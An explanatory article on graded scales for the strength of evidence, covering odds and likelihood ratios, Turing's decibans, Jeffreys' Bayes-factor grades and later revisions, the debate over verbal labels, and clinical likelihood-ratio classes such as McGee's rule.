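# Graded Scales for the Strength of Evidence

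## Odds, likelihood ratios and the logarithm of evidence

A graded scale for the strength of evidence is a short list of named classes, such as "weak", "substantial" and "decisive", separated by numerical boundaries. Statisticians use such scales to report how far a set of data favours one hypothesis over another. Doctors use them for diagnostic tests, forensic scientists for traces from a crime scene, and geneticists for judging whether a gene variant causes disease. The names and boundaries differ between fields, but the underlying number is nearly always the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. This section starts with odds because the likelihood ratio multiplies them.

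### From probability to odds

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If the probability is p, the odds are

odds = p / (1 − p), and going back, p = odds / (1 + odds).

A probability of 0.9 gives odds of 9 (gamblers say "9 to 1 on"), a probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1, or "evens", and a probability of 0.1 gives odds of 1/9. Odds are useful because a piece of evidence multiplies them by the same number whatever they were beforehand, which is not true of probabilities.

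Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E as P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E). Write the same formula for the hypothesis that H is false, divide one by the other, and the awkward term P(E) cancels:

P(H given E) / P(not-H given E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)]

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Turing (2015) called this the "factor principle" in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that Britain kept secret for decades, and illustrated it with invented figures. Suppose that one man in five dies of heart failure, that two thirds of those men die in bed, and that a quarter of men who die of other causes do. For a man who died in bed, the prior odds on heart failure are 1/4 and the likelihood ratio is (2/3)/(1/4), or 8/3. The posterior odds are therefore 2/3, so the evidence raises the probability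 of heart failure from 20% to 40%, which still leaves it less likely than not.

### A diagnostic example

In medicine the prior and posterior probabilities go by the names pre-test and post-test probability, and the likelihood ratio comes from two properties of the test. Sensitivity is the proportion of people with the disease who test positive. Specificity is the proportion of people without the disease who test negative. So

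likelihood ratio of a positive result = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

likelihood ratio of a negative result = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, use the example of a history of heavy smoking as a "test" for obstructive airway disease, which narrows the passages of the lungs. Of 148 patients with the disease, 42 had smoked at least 40 pack-years (a pack-year is a packet a day for a year), compared with 2 of 144 patients without it. Sensitivity is 28.4%, specificity is 98.6%, and the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 20.4 from the raw counts, or 20.3 from the rounded percentages.

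Take a patient whose symptoms suggest a pre-test probability of 0.1. The pre-test odds are 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 20.4 gives post-test odds of 2.27, and 2.27/3.27 gives a post-test probability of 0.69. Counting people gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such patients, 100 have the disease, and about 28 of them are heavy smokers. Of the other 900, about 12 or 13 are heavy smokers, so roughly 28 of the 41 heavy smokers have the disease.

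A negative result changes the probability of disease much less. Its likelihood ratio is 0.73, which lowers the same patient's probability from 10% to about 7.5%. Most people with the disease did not smoke that heavily, so the absence of heavy smoking is only weak evidence against it.

The figure of 20.4 is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on only two patients without the disease who smoked that much. Had there been a third, the ratio would have been 13.6. Deeks and Altman note that confidence intervals for likelihood ratios are calculated in the same way as those for risk ratios, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval here from about 5 to about 83. They also warn against reducing a graded finding to positive or negative. The original smoking data had four categories, each with its own likelihood ratio, and a cut at 40 pack-years merges three of them.

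### Hypotheses with an unknown parameter

Each hypothesis so far gives the evidence a definite probability, but many hypotheses do not. Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses. If the coin is fair, the particular sequence observed has probability 0.5¹⁰, about 0.00098. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, the sequence has probability 0.8⁸ × 0.2², about 0.0067, and the likelihood ratio is 6.9 in favour of that bias. But nobody proposed 80% before the tosses. The rival hypothesis was only that the coin is biased, and the probability of the sequence under it depends on how biased the coin is.

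Statisticians call such a hypothesis composite. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) note in *E-values as statistical evidence* that the plain likelihood ratio is not immediately well defined for it. One solution is to use the parameter value that fits the data best, which gives the generalised likelihood ratio, 6.9 in this case. But "any bias from 0 to 100%" includes 50%, so its best value always fits at least as well as the fair coin, and this ratio can never favour the fair coin, however even the tosses.

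The other repair is to average the likelihood ratios. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), I. J. Good proved that the ratio for a composite hypothesis is the weighted average of the ratios for its separate cases, with each case weighted by its probability if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the biased coin lands heads 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, with equal weight on each. The four likelihood ratios against a fair coin are 2.8, 5.3, 6.9 and 4.4, and their average is 4.8.

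With a continuous parameter θ the average becomes an integral:

P(data given H) = ∫ P(data given θ) π(θ) dθ

The function π is the parameter prior, the distribution of plausible parameter values assumed within the hypothesis. The ratio of two such averaged likelihoods is the Bayes factor. For the coin, a parameter prior that spreads weight evenly over every value from 0 to 1 gives a Bayes factor of only 2.1 for bias. Half of that weight falls on coins that favour tails, which make the observed sequence less probable than a fair coin does. A coin that lands heads 20% of the time, for example, makes it about 600 times less probable. When both hypotheses fix their parameters exactly, there is nothing to average, and the Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio.

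The parameter prior is easy to confuse with the prior odds. Chugg and colleagues stress that the posterior odds depend on both, while the Bayes factor needs only the parameter priors. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) illustrates the difference with a calculation that the biologist Haldane published in 1932 about a species of primrose with twelve pairs of chromosomes. If two genes lie on different chromosomes, half the offspring should show a new combination of the parental traits. If they share a chromosome, the fraction is some unknown value below a half. Haldane considered a family of 400 seedlings, 160 of which showed a new combination.

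Haldane's prior odds on a shared chromosome were 1 to 11, since two genes picked at random have a one in twelve chance of being on the same one of the twelve chromosome pairs. His parameter prior spread the unknown fraction evenly between 0 and a half. The data then have probability 2/401 if the genes share a chromosome and about 0.000013 if they do not, so the Bayes factor is about 386. Multiplying this by the prior odds gives posterior odds of 35 to 1, in line with Haldane's answer of 0.028 for the probability of different chromosomes. A geneticist with other reasons to suspect a shared chromosome would change the prior odds but not the Bayes factor.

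### Adding instead of multiplying

When evidence arrives in many pieces, the likelihood ratios multiply, and long products are tiresome. Logarithms turn them into sums. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio or Bayes factor is the weight of evidence, and the rule becomes

log posterior odds = log prior odds + weight of evidence.

Turing measured the strength of evidence in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. He extended his heart-failure example to three findings.

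| Finding | Share of heart-failure deaths | Share of other deaths | Likelihood ratio | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died in bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.67 | 4.3 |
| Father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2.40 | 3.8 |
| Bedroom on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 | 10.0 |

The evidence totals 18.1 decibans. Adding the prior odds of 1/4, or −6.0 decibans, gives 12.1 decibans, which is odds of 16 to 1 in favor of heart failure.

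The sum is right only if the findings are independent of one another both among men who died of heart failure and among men who died of something else. Turing stated both conditions, but they fail easily. Sick men may move to a ground-floor bedroom because they are already confined to bed, and then the second finding partly repeats the first. In the extreme case, where two findings always occur together, the second adds nothing, and adding both counts the same evidence twice.

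Composite hypotheses break the simple sum for a different reason. Suppose the coin that gave eight heads in ten tosses does so again. With the even parameter prior, each batch taken separately has a Bayes factor of 2.1, or 3.2 decibans, and the two add to 6.3. But the pooled record of 16 heads in 20 has a Bayes factor of 10.3, or 10.1 decibans. After the first ten tosses, the plausible biases lean towards heads, and the second batch gives 7.0 decibans when judged from that revised parameter prior. The weights add correctly if each new piece of evidence is judged in the light of the earlier ones. In the later survey *Weight of Evidence*, Good remarked that adding separately computed weights usually requires both hypotheses to be simple, with no free parameter.

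The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits, base e gives natural units, and base 10 gives bans, each worth ten decibans. One bit is 3.01 decibans and one natural unit is 4.34.

| Likelihood ratio | Bits | Natural units | Bans | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | −3.32 | −2.30 | −1.00 | −10.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 1.61 | 0.70 | 7.0 |
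| 10 | 3.32 | 2.30 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 4.32 | 3.00 | 1.30 | 13.0 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 4.61 | 2.00 | 20.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 6.91 | 3.00 | 30.0 |

On a logarithmic scale, ratios of 10 and 1/10 are equally far from zero, which suits evidence that can point both ways. Decibans also make mental arithmetic easier. Good's 1950 book gives the example of a hat containing ten fair dice and one loaded die that shows a six a third of the time. Someone draws a die at random and throws eight sixes in nine throws. The hypothesis that the die is loaded starts at −10 decibans, gains 3 for each six and loses 1 for the other throw. It ends at 13 decibans, or odds of 20 to 1 in its favour.

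The name "ban" comes from codebreaking. At Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, Turing devised a statistical method for identifying the right-most wheel in the German navy's Enigma cipher machine. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) explains why this mattered. Naval operators chose three wheels from eight, which allowed 336 orders, far more than the 60 that Bletchley's search machines faced with army traffic. Clerks entered weights of evidence on sheets printed in Banbury, so the method became "Banburismus" and the unit became the ban, as Good recounted in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (1979), once secrecy had lifted. Good's 1950 book, published while the work was still secret, credited Turing with borrowing the decibel from acoustics and did not mention Banbury. The philosopher C. S. Peirce had used the phrase "weight of evidence" for the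 same logarithm in 1878, but Good built a theory on it in the decades after his book. He thought a deciban, or half of one, was about the smallest change in evidence that a person can perceive.

### Strength, probability and action

The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is, which is a separate question from how probable the hypothesis now is or what anyone should do about it. The statistician Richard Royall based his account of evidence on this division, and many of his colleagues accepted it. Error Statistics' *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), a critical blog post, grants only that it sounds sensible "at first". Chugg and colleagues describe an opposing tradition, descending from Fisher, Neyman and Pearson, in which the strength of a result cannot be separated from how often the procedure behind it would mislead. On that view, a ratio of 20 has no fixed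 strength until one knows how the investigator obtained it.

Evidence of the same strength can lead to very different probabilities, depending on the starting probability. The smoking history, with its likelihood ratio of 20.4, raises a patient's probability of disease from 1% to 17%, from 10% to 69%, or from 50% to 95%. Good gave a more extreme example. If someone commits a crime in London and nothing else is known, the odds that a particular Londoner did it start at roughly −70 decibans, or one in ten million. Evidence of 60 decibans, a likelihood ratio of a million, would still leave the odds at 10 to 1 against guilt.

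Whether to act depends on the consequences as well as the probability. A 69% chance of airway disease is ample reason for a cheap breathing test but a poor reason for a dangerous operation, though the evidence and the probability are the same. In Good's discussion of factory inspectors testing a batch item by item, the point at which they should stop and decide depends on the initial odds, the gains and losses from accepting or rejecting the batch rightly or wrongly, and the cost of testing one more item.

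## Jeffreys' grades for Bayes factors and the scales that followed

The best-known scale for Bayes factors comes from Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge astronomer and geophysicist who developed his own theory of significance tests in the 1930s. At the time, scientists usually decided that two measurements really differed if the gap exceeded some multiple of its standard error. In *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability*, Jeffreys (1935) called that multiple "rather arbitrary" and set out to replace it with a probability.

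### Jeffreys' K

Jeffreys first asked whether two large populations contain the same proportion of some trait, given a sample from each. He gave each answer, that the proportions are equal or that they differ, a prior probability of one half. He reasoned that, without other information, the alternatives named in a question start out equally probable. He described this choice as a formal way of admitting that we do not know, not an opinion about how often such hypotheses turn out true. Within each hypothesis, he gave the unknown proportions a uniform prior from 0 to 1.

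Thirteen years later, in the second edition of *Theory of Probability*, Jeffreys (1948) called the half-and-half rule the simplicity postulate. It applies when earlier considerations single out one value of a parameter, such as a difference of zero or a chance of one half. That value gets half the prior probability, and all the other values share the rest.

The quantity he calculated from this set-up was K. In what he called the standard case, where both hypotheses start at one half, K is the posterior odds on the null hypothesis, the one that fixes the parameter at its special value. The prior odds are then 1, so K is also the Bayes factor in favour of the null. For x heads in n tosses, with the biased coin's chance spread evenly from 0 to 1,

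K = (n + 1) × (number of ways to get x heads in n tosses) / 2ⁿ.

For the coin that landed heads eight times in ten, K is 11 × 45 / 1,024, or 0.48. Researchers now usually quote the inverse, written BF₁₀, which here is 2.1, as found earlier.

### The grades

Jeffreys did not think K needed much precision. It "is not a physical magnitude", he wrote in an appendix of tables, and its purpose is to grade how decisive the evidence is. He thought it made no practical difference to anyone whether the odds against a hypothesis were 10⁴ to 1 or 10¹⁰ to 1. He therefore tabulated only five values of K, at steps of half a power of ten, and named the bands between them. The last column below adds the posterior probability of the null hypothesis that each band implies, given a prior probability of one half.

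| Grade | K | 1/K (BF₁₀) | Jeffreys' description | Probability of the null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 1 | below 1 | null hypothesis supported | above 50% |
| 1 | 1 to 0.32 | 1 to 3.2 | "not worth more than a bare mention" | 50% to 24% |
| 2 | 0.32 to 0.1 | 3.2 to 10 | substantial | 24% to 9% |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.032 | 10 to 32 | strong | 9% to 3% |
| 4 | 0.032 to 0.01 | 32 to 100 | very strong | 3% to 1% |
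| 5 | below 0.01 | above 100 | decisive | below 1% |

Jeffreys gave short reasons for three of the boundaries. He thought odds of about 3 to 1, which correspond to a K of 10^(−1/2), were hardly worth mentioning in support of a new discovery. He held that at a K of one tenth or less, we can be strongly confident that a result will survive future investigation. One hundredth was his limit for rejecting the null hypothesis unconditionally. He also remarked that other statisticians spoke of their 5 per cent and 1 per cent significance points much as he would speak of K = 10^(−1/2) and K = 1/10. He offered no argument for the boundary at 10^(−3/2) or for using half powers of ten in general.

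The even spacing does at least make the tables simple. For a test of an even chance, with a large number of observations n,

K ≈ √(2n/π) × e^(−χ²/2),

where χ² is the standard measure of the gap between observed and expected counts. Each step of half a power of ten adds the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, to the χ² required. For 100 observations the five boundaries fall at 4.2, 6.4, 8.8, 11.1 and 13.4.

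A reader in 1948 would have worked out χ² and looked up the grade. Eight heads in ten tosses give a χ² of 3.6. In the table, K = 1 corresponds to a χ² of 1.8 and K = 10^(−1/2) to 4.2, so this result is grade 1, worth only a bare mention. Sixteen heads in twenty give a χ² of 7.2, exactly the figure printed for K = 1/10, which is the boundary between substantial and strong. The exact formula gives K = 0.097, which is barely strong.

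That would not have worried Jeffreys, who wrote that it will seldom matter appreciably if K is wrong by as much as a factor of 3. A grade on his scale is a factor of 3.2 wide, so he considered an error of nearly a whole grade usually harmless. He did object to careless rounding of the data, and condemned giving uncertainties to a single figure. Suppose someone reports an estimate of 5 ± 2 from 200 observations. The unrounded figures could be 4.5 ± 2.5, which is grade 0 and so supports the null hypothesis, or 5.5 ± 1.5, which is grade 4.

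Jeffreys wrote that whichever hypothesis the evidence supports best becomes the one to use until further notice. Even a grade 1 result would therefore be enough to switch hypotheses provisionally, so the grades were not rules for deciding which hypothesis to use.

Small samples cannot reach the upper grades. Six observations that all agree give a K of 7/64, or 0.109, which misses "strong", and it takes ten unanimous observations to bring K close to 0.01. Small samples can support the null hypothesis even less strongly. The most that six tosses can do is K = 2.2, from three heads and three tails. In Jeffreys' 1935 problem, two samples of 40 could favour equal proportions by at most about 3.6 to 1, and two samples of 100,000 by about 178 to 1. Jeffreys put all results that favour the null in grade 0, however large K is, whereas most later scales mirror the bands, so that a K of 20 gets the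 same label as a K of 1/20. Mirrored labels can take very different amounts of data to reach. With a uniform prior on the probability of heads, seven heads in a row give a Bayes factor of 16 for bias, while a Bayes factor of 10 for fairness takes about 156 tosses split evenly.

### Kass and Raftery's revision

Most statisticians next met the scale in a review article, *Bayes Factors* by Kass and Raftery (1995), published sixty years after Jeffreys' first paper on these tests. They used the reciprocal of K, because people are more used to weighing evidence against a null hypothesis, and began with a simplified form of Jeffreys' scale. It combines his "strong" and "very strong" grades into one band from 10 to 100, leaving cut-offs of 3.2, 10 and 100.

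They then proposed their own scale, based on twice the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor. The factor of two puts it on the same scale as the likelihood ratio test statistic, which their readers already knew and which is twice the natural logarithm of the generalised likelihood ratio. For eight heads in ten tosses, that statistic is 3.9, while twice the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which averages over the possible biases, is 1.5.

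Kass and Raftery's cut-offs on this scale are 2, 6 and 10, corresponding to Bayes factors of about 3, 20 and 150. They labelled the resulting categories "not worth more than a bare mention", "positive", "strong" and "very strong". They deliberately raised the threshold for strong evidence from 10 to 20, describing this simply as a change in the requirement. They wrote that, from their own experience, the categories "seem to furnish appropriate guidelines". They saw the categories as a rough description of scientific standards, which vary with context, and not as a calibration of the Bayes factor, since probability already has a meaning in terms of bets. As an example, they gave an argument that forensic evidence alone should need posterior odds of at least 1,000 to be conclusive in a criminal trial.

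The two columns of their table do not quite agree because the cut-offs are rounded. A Bayes factor of 2.9 is graded as a bare mention in the ratio column, but twice its logarithm is 2.13, which is graded as positive in the other column. *Approximate Bayes factors* (Raftery, 1996) gave the lower cut-off on the logarithmic scale as 2.2, which removes that discrepancy.

### Goodman, Lee and Wagenmakers, and the cosmologists

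Steven Goodman proposed a scale for medical readers in 1999. Dudbridge (2022), in *A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors*, summarises it as weak up to 5, moderate up to 10, strong up to 20 and very strong up to 100. Dudbridge compares it with the scales of Jeffreys and of Kass and Raftery, and with Richard Royall's benchmarks of 8 and 32. The scales differ in how they describe a given value and in how much evidence counts as strong. Dudbridge attributes these differences to each author's reliance on personal experience.

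The scale that now dominates in psychology appeared in Michael Lee and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers' 2013 textbook *Bayesian Cognitive Modeling*. They rounded Jeffreys' 3.2 and 32 to 3 and 30, and changed "not worth more than a bare mention" to "anecdotal", "substantial" to "moderate", and "decisive" to "extreme". According to *Jeffreys' scale*, a page in the online statistics reference StatLect, they thought "substantial" sounded too decisive. The labels spread with JASP, a free statistics program from Wagenmakers and colleagues that marks them on its plots. Their guide to the program, *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part II* (2018), suggests splitting the moderate band into "mild" from 3 to 6 and "moderate" from 6 to 10.

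Cosmologists who compare models by Bayes factor usually work in natural logarithms, with cut-offs at 1, 2.5 and 5. The labels vary, but a common set is "inconclusive", "weak", "moderate" and "strong". The cut-offs look like Jeffreys' 1.15, 2.30 and 4.61 rounded to convenient numbers, but rounding 4.61 up to 5 raises the Bayes factor required for the top grade from 100 to 148. The lowest and highest cut-offs are the same as Kass and Raftery's, whose middle cut-off is 3 rather than 2.5.

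| Scale | Cut-offs as Bayes factors | As natural logarithms | Labels, weakest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys, 1948 | 3.2, 10, 32, 100 | 1.15, 2.30, 3.45, 4.61 | bare mention, substantial, strong, very strong, decisive |
| Jeffreys as pooled by Kass and Raftery | 3.2, 10, 100 | 1.15, 2.30, 4.61 | bare mention, substantial, strong, decisive |
| Kass and Raftery, 1995 | 3, 20, 150 | 1, 3, 5 | bare mention, positive, strong, very strong |
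| Goodman, 1999 | 5, 10, 20 (ends at 100) | 1.61, 2.30, 3.00 (ends at 4.61) | weak, moderate, strong, very strong |
| Lee and Wagenmakers, 2013 | 3, 10, 30, 100 | 1.10, 2.30, 3.40, 4.61 | anecdotal, moderate, strong, very strong, extreme |
| Cosmologists | 2.7, 12, 148 | 1, 2.5, 5 | inconclusive, weak, moderate, strong |

None of these revisions came with a derivation. *How to Measure Evidence and Its Strength* (2023), a paper on rival measures of evidence, finds no good argument for Jeffreys' scale and notes that the later revisions do not address whether a given value represents the same strength of evidence in different settings.

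The choice of scale affects how strong a result sounds. The next table classifies the ratios worked out earlier (two from coin tosses, one from the smoking history and one from Haldane's primroses) and two invented values.

| Evidence | Ratio | Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery | Goodman | Lee and Wagenmakers | Cosmologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 heads in 10 | 2.1 | bare mention | bare mention | weak | anecdotal | inconclusive |
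| Invented value | 5 | substantial | positive | weak | moderate | weak |
| 16 heads in 20 | 10.3 | strong | positive | strong | strong | weak |
| Heavy smoking | 20.4 | strong | strong | very strong | strong | moderate |
| Invented value | 120 | decisive | strong | no label | extreme | moderate |
| Haldane's primroses | 386 | decisive | very strong | no label | extreme | strong |

The scales agree fairly well for small Bayes factors and diverge for larger ones. Sixteen heads in twenty tosses give a Bayes factor of 10.3 in favor of a biased coin, which is strong evidence on a scale used in psychology but weak evidence on one used in cosmology. A Bayes factor of 120 is decisive on Jeffreys' scale but only moderate on the cosmology scale.

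### What people mean by "Jeffreys' scale"

This would matter less if authors named the scale they used, but they often credit Jeffreys with someone else's. StatLect lists three versions of "Jeffreys' scale" that statisticians use, and one of them is Kass and Raftery's, with cut-offs at 3, 20 and 150. *Is the Jeffreys' scale a reliable tool for Bayesian model comparison* (2012), which tests the scale on cosmological models, uses the name for the thresholds used in cosmology.

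Psychologists tend to attribute Lee and Wagenmakers' labels to Jeffreys. *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference*, a study of how much experts' parameter priors change results, describes Jeffreys' classification as anecdotal from 1 to 3, moderate from 3 to 10 and strong above 10. Jeffreys used neither "anecdotal" nor "moderate" as a grade. *Recognising and reacting to angry and happy facial expressions*, a study of reaction times, cites Jeffreys' 1961 edition for a scale with cut-offs at 3.2, 10 and 100 and the labels anecdotal, moderate, strong and decisive. This scale combines Kass and Raftery's pooled cut-offs with two of Lee and Wagenmakers' labels and Jeffreys' "decisive".

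Some authors are more careful. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) credits Jeffreys with the idea of the classification and identifies its table as Kass and Raftery's amended version. *Metacognitive bias resulting from trade-off between local and global motion signals*, a study of visual perception, reports Bayes factors as natural logarithms and correctly gives the boundaries at half-powers of ten as 1.15, 2.30, 3.45 and 4.60.

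A software default can determine which scale a researcher uses without the researcher noticing. In R, a statistical programming language, the function interpret_bf turns a Bayes factor into a label. Its documentation, *Interpret Bayes Factor (BF)*, lists "jeffreys1961" as the default rule set and "raftery1995" as an alternative, and users can also supply their own rules.

The labels are also now used for comparisons unlike the one Jeffreys designed them for. *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (2026), a study of people generating ideas with AI, compares sketching with typing and prints the cut-offs 3, 10, 30 and 100 in logarithmic form. Its H₀ is that typing scores higher than sketching, whereas Jeffreys' null would be that they score the same. The paper warns that the classes are heuristic, but the change of question can matter more than the choice of cut-offs. For the earlier coin with eight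 heads in ten tosses, on the even parameter prior, the Bayes factor for "biased" against "fair" is 2.1, which is anecdotal. The Bayes factor for "favours heads" against "favours tails" is 29.6, which is strong and almost very strong. The two differ, although the tosses are the same, because the second comparison leaves out the possibility that the coin is fair.

### The argument over labels

Richard Morey, who co-wrote a widely used R package for calculating Bayes factors, objected to labels altogether in a 2015 blog post, *On verbal categories for the interpretation of Bayes factors*. He was writing for researchers who were leaving behind what he called "the cozy certainty" of p < .05 and wanted to know how large a Bayes factor they needed. He wrote of labels, "I don't like them, and think they are unnecessary." There is a good case that they are unnecessary, because a reader can take a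 Bayes factor of 3.7 directly as a ratio of probabilities, and "moderate" adds no information to it. *Bayesian alternatives for common null-hypothesis significance tests in psychiatry*, a guide for beginners, leaves its worked examples unlabelled partly for this reason. Its other reason is that no rigid scheme suits every question, since an implausible claim should need more evidence than usual.

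Mac Giolla and Ly (2019), in *What to do with all these Bayes factors*, objected to the boundaries between classes. They were commenting on a 2019 study by Lara Warmelink and colleagues of whether unexpected interview questions help to detect lies, which reported 22 Bayes factors. Nineteen lay between 1/3 and 3 and so counted as weak. Warmelink and colleagues interpreted the other three, which were 3.58, 3.64 and, in the opposite direction, 4.76, as moderate evidence. Mac Giolla and Ly asked how different 3.58 really is from 2.8, which would have been weak. Starting from even odds, 3.58 gives a 78% probability that the effect exists and 2.8 gives 74%. They called the verbal distinction "somewhat misguided" and urged researchers to report the number or the resulting probability.

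Bayes factors of 2.8 and 3.58 fall in different classes, but the gap between them is 1.1 decibans in Turing's units, about the smallest change in evidence that Good thought a person could perceive. A Bayes factor of 9.9 gets the same moderate label as 3.58, despite being nearly three times as large and raising a probability of 50% to 91%. Any division of a continuous scale will separate some similar results and group some that differ more. This does harm when readers treat the boundary as a finding, and *Expert agreement in prior elicitation* notes that people often perceive a jump across a threshold as a qualitative change.

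A modest change of parameter prior can cause such a jump. Nicebread's *What does a Bayes factor feel like*, a blog post on teaching the subject, gives a Bayes factor of 2.7 for a draw of two marbles of one colour and nine of the other, tested against an equal mixture. With a uniform parameter prior, the same draw gives 2,048 / (12 × 55), or 3.1. The first result counts as anecdotal evidence and the second as moderate, but Jeffreys, who tolerated differences of a factor of 3, would have thought the gap too small to discuss.

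Defenders of labels mostly accept these points. In the JASP guide, Wagenmakers and his co-authors joke that God loves a Bayes factor of 2.5 nearly as much as one of 3.5. They call the categories approximate but keep them to make scientific communication easier. Nicebread says people crave verbal interpretations of raw numbers, but worries that 3 could become another sacred threshold like .05. Even the psychiatry guide includes Lee and Wagenmakers' scheme as a preliminary frame of reference for readers new to Bayes factors.

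The defenders are probably right that most readers have no feel for the numbers. In a classroom exercise that Nicebread describes, volunteers draw marbles from a bag at ten cents each until they are fairly sure whether the two colours are equally common. They often stop while the Bayes factor is still in the anecdotal range, and a split of two against nine already looks conclusive to most people. People can also underestimate the evidence. In a plot of men's and women's heights with a Bayes factor of 14.5, which is strong on most of the scales, the teacher who wrote the post saw no obvious difference until the heights were sorted. This is one teacher's experience, with no controlled comparison, but it suggests that intuition misjudges Bayes factors in both directions, and labels at least partly correct for that.

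The lowest cut-off has the most concrete explanation. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project*, which recalculated the evidence from a large set of replicated psychology experiments, calls a factor of 3 weak because it moves a reader from even odds to only 75%. That leaves a one in four chance of being wrong, the same as the chance of guessing a random card's suit. A sceptic who starts at 10 to 1 against the effect would still give it only a 23% probability. An explanation like this gives newcomers a feel for the number that the word "anecdotal" does not, and it takes about as long to read as a table of labels.

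Dudbridge points out that the adjectives in these scales predate the growth of very large data sets, and that evidence considered strong then may not seem so now. Readers from different cultures may also interpret the same English word differently. His own proposal drops the adjectives and counts evidence in numbered units, although someone must still decide how many units are enough.

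## Classes of diagnostic power in clinical medicine

Doctors also grade likelihood ratios, for a more immediate purpose than Jeffreys had. A physician wants to know whether a test result will change the probability of disease enough to change the treatment, and rarely has time for arithmetic. One clinical scheme sorts ratios by how much they should change the probability. A second converts each ratio into a step on a logarithmic scale, so that a doctor can combine several findings by adding.

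### Cut-offs at 2, 5 and 10

The older scheme belongs to evidence-based medicine, a 1990s movement that taught doctors to apply published research to their own patients. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett (1994), in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, explained how to read an article about a diagnostic test. Their main example was a lung scan for pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lung. Radiologists report the scan in one of four categories, and a study had compared the scans of 251 patients with an embolism and 630 without.

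The guide follows two patients. One is a 78-year-old woman who becomes breathless ten days after surgery, with a pre-test probability of about 70%. The other is an anxious 28-year-old man who becomes breathless after a ten-hour car journey, with a pre-test probability of about 20%.

| Scan result | With embolism | Without embolism | Likelihood ratio | Woman, from 70% | Man, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
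| High probability | 102 | 14 | 18.3 | 98% | 82% |
| Intermediate probability | 105 | 217 | 1.2 | 74% | 23% |
| Low probability | 39 | 273 | 0.36 | 46% | 8% |
| Normal or near normal | 5 | 126 | 0.10 | 19% | 2% |

Jaeschke and his co-authors then asked what counts as a large likelihood ratio. They expected doctors to develop their own sense of this through daily use, and offered four classes "as a rough guide" in the meantime.

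| Ratio in favour of disease | Ratio against disease | Expected change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| above 10 | below 0.1 | large and often conclusive |
| 5 to 10 | 0.1 to 0.2 | moderate |
| 2 to 5 | 0.2 to 0.5 | small, sometimes important |
| 1 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | small, rarely important |

They gave no derivation, but others adopted the classes. The American Academy of Family Physicians teaches them in its tutorial *Likelihood ratios, predictive values, and post-test probabilities*, and a 2024 review, *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies*, prints nearly the same table.

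The problem with the labels in the last column is that they describe a change in probability, which also depends on the starting probability, whereas Jeffreys' labels describe the evidence. A near-normal scan lowers the woman's probability by 51 percentage points and the man's by 18. It is not conclusive for her, since she still has a 19% chance of a potentially fatal clot. The AAFP tutorial gives a clearer example, in which one score on a pneumonia checklist has a likelihood ratio of 12, placing it in the top class. In an emergency department, where about 20% of the patients in question have pneumonia, that score raises the probability to 76%. In primary care, where about 4% do, the same score raises the probability to only 34%, so most primary care patients with this "often conclusive" finding do not have pneumonia.

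Even so, the likelihood ratio is a better guide than the "Spin and Snout" mnemonic, which medical students still learn as the rule that specific findings rule a disease in and sensitive findings rule it out. Nunes de Alencar (2026) notes that sensitivity and specificity remain the dominant measures of diagnostic tests, although likelihood ratios suit clinical reasoning better. The mnemonic can fail badly. A test with a specificity of 90% seems useful for ruling a disease in, but if its sensitivity is only 10%, its positive likelihood ratio is 1 and a positive result does not change the probability of disease.

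A test's class can change with the patients tested and the person reading the results. Jaeschke and colleagues point out that likelihood ratios move away from 1 when all the patients with the disease have severe cases, and towards 1 when all have mild ones. Ratios also move towards 1 when the patients without the disease have other conditions that produce similar results. In the lung-scan study, two radiologists disagreed on 25% of the intermediate scans and 30% of the low-probability ones. Calling a scan low-probability rather than intermediate changes the ratio from 1.2, almost no evidence, to 0.36, modest evidence against a clot.

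### McGee's rule

*Simplifying Likelihood Ratios* (McGee, 2002) gives doctors easily remembered numbers for describing the classes as changes in probability. A ratio of 2 raises the probability of disease by about 15 percentage points, a ratio of 5 by about 30, and a ratio of 10 by about 45. The inverses, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, lower it by the same amounts. Estimates above 100% count as 100%, and those below 0% count as 0%.

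McGee's example is ascites, an accumulation of fluid in the abdomen. If a patient has a 40% chance of ascites, finding bulging flanks (likelihood ratio 2.0) raises it to about 55% by the rule, compared with an exact figure of 57%. For pre-test probabilities between 10% and 90%, McGee found the rule accurate to within 10 percentage points, with an average error of 4.

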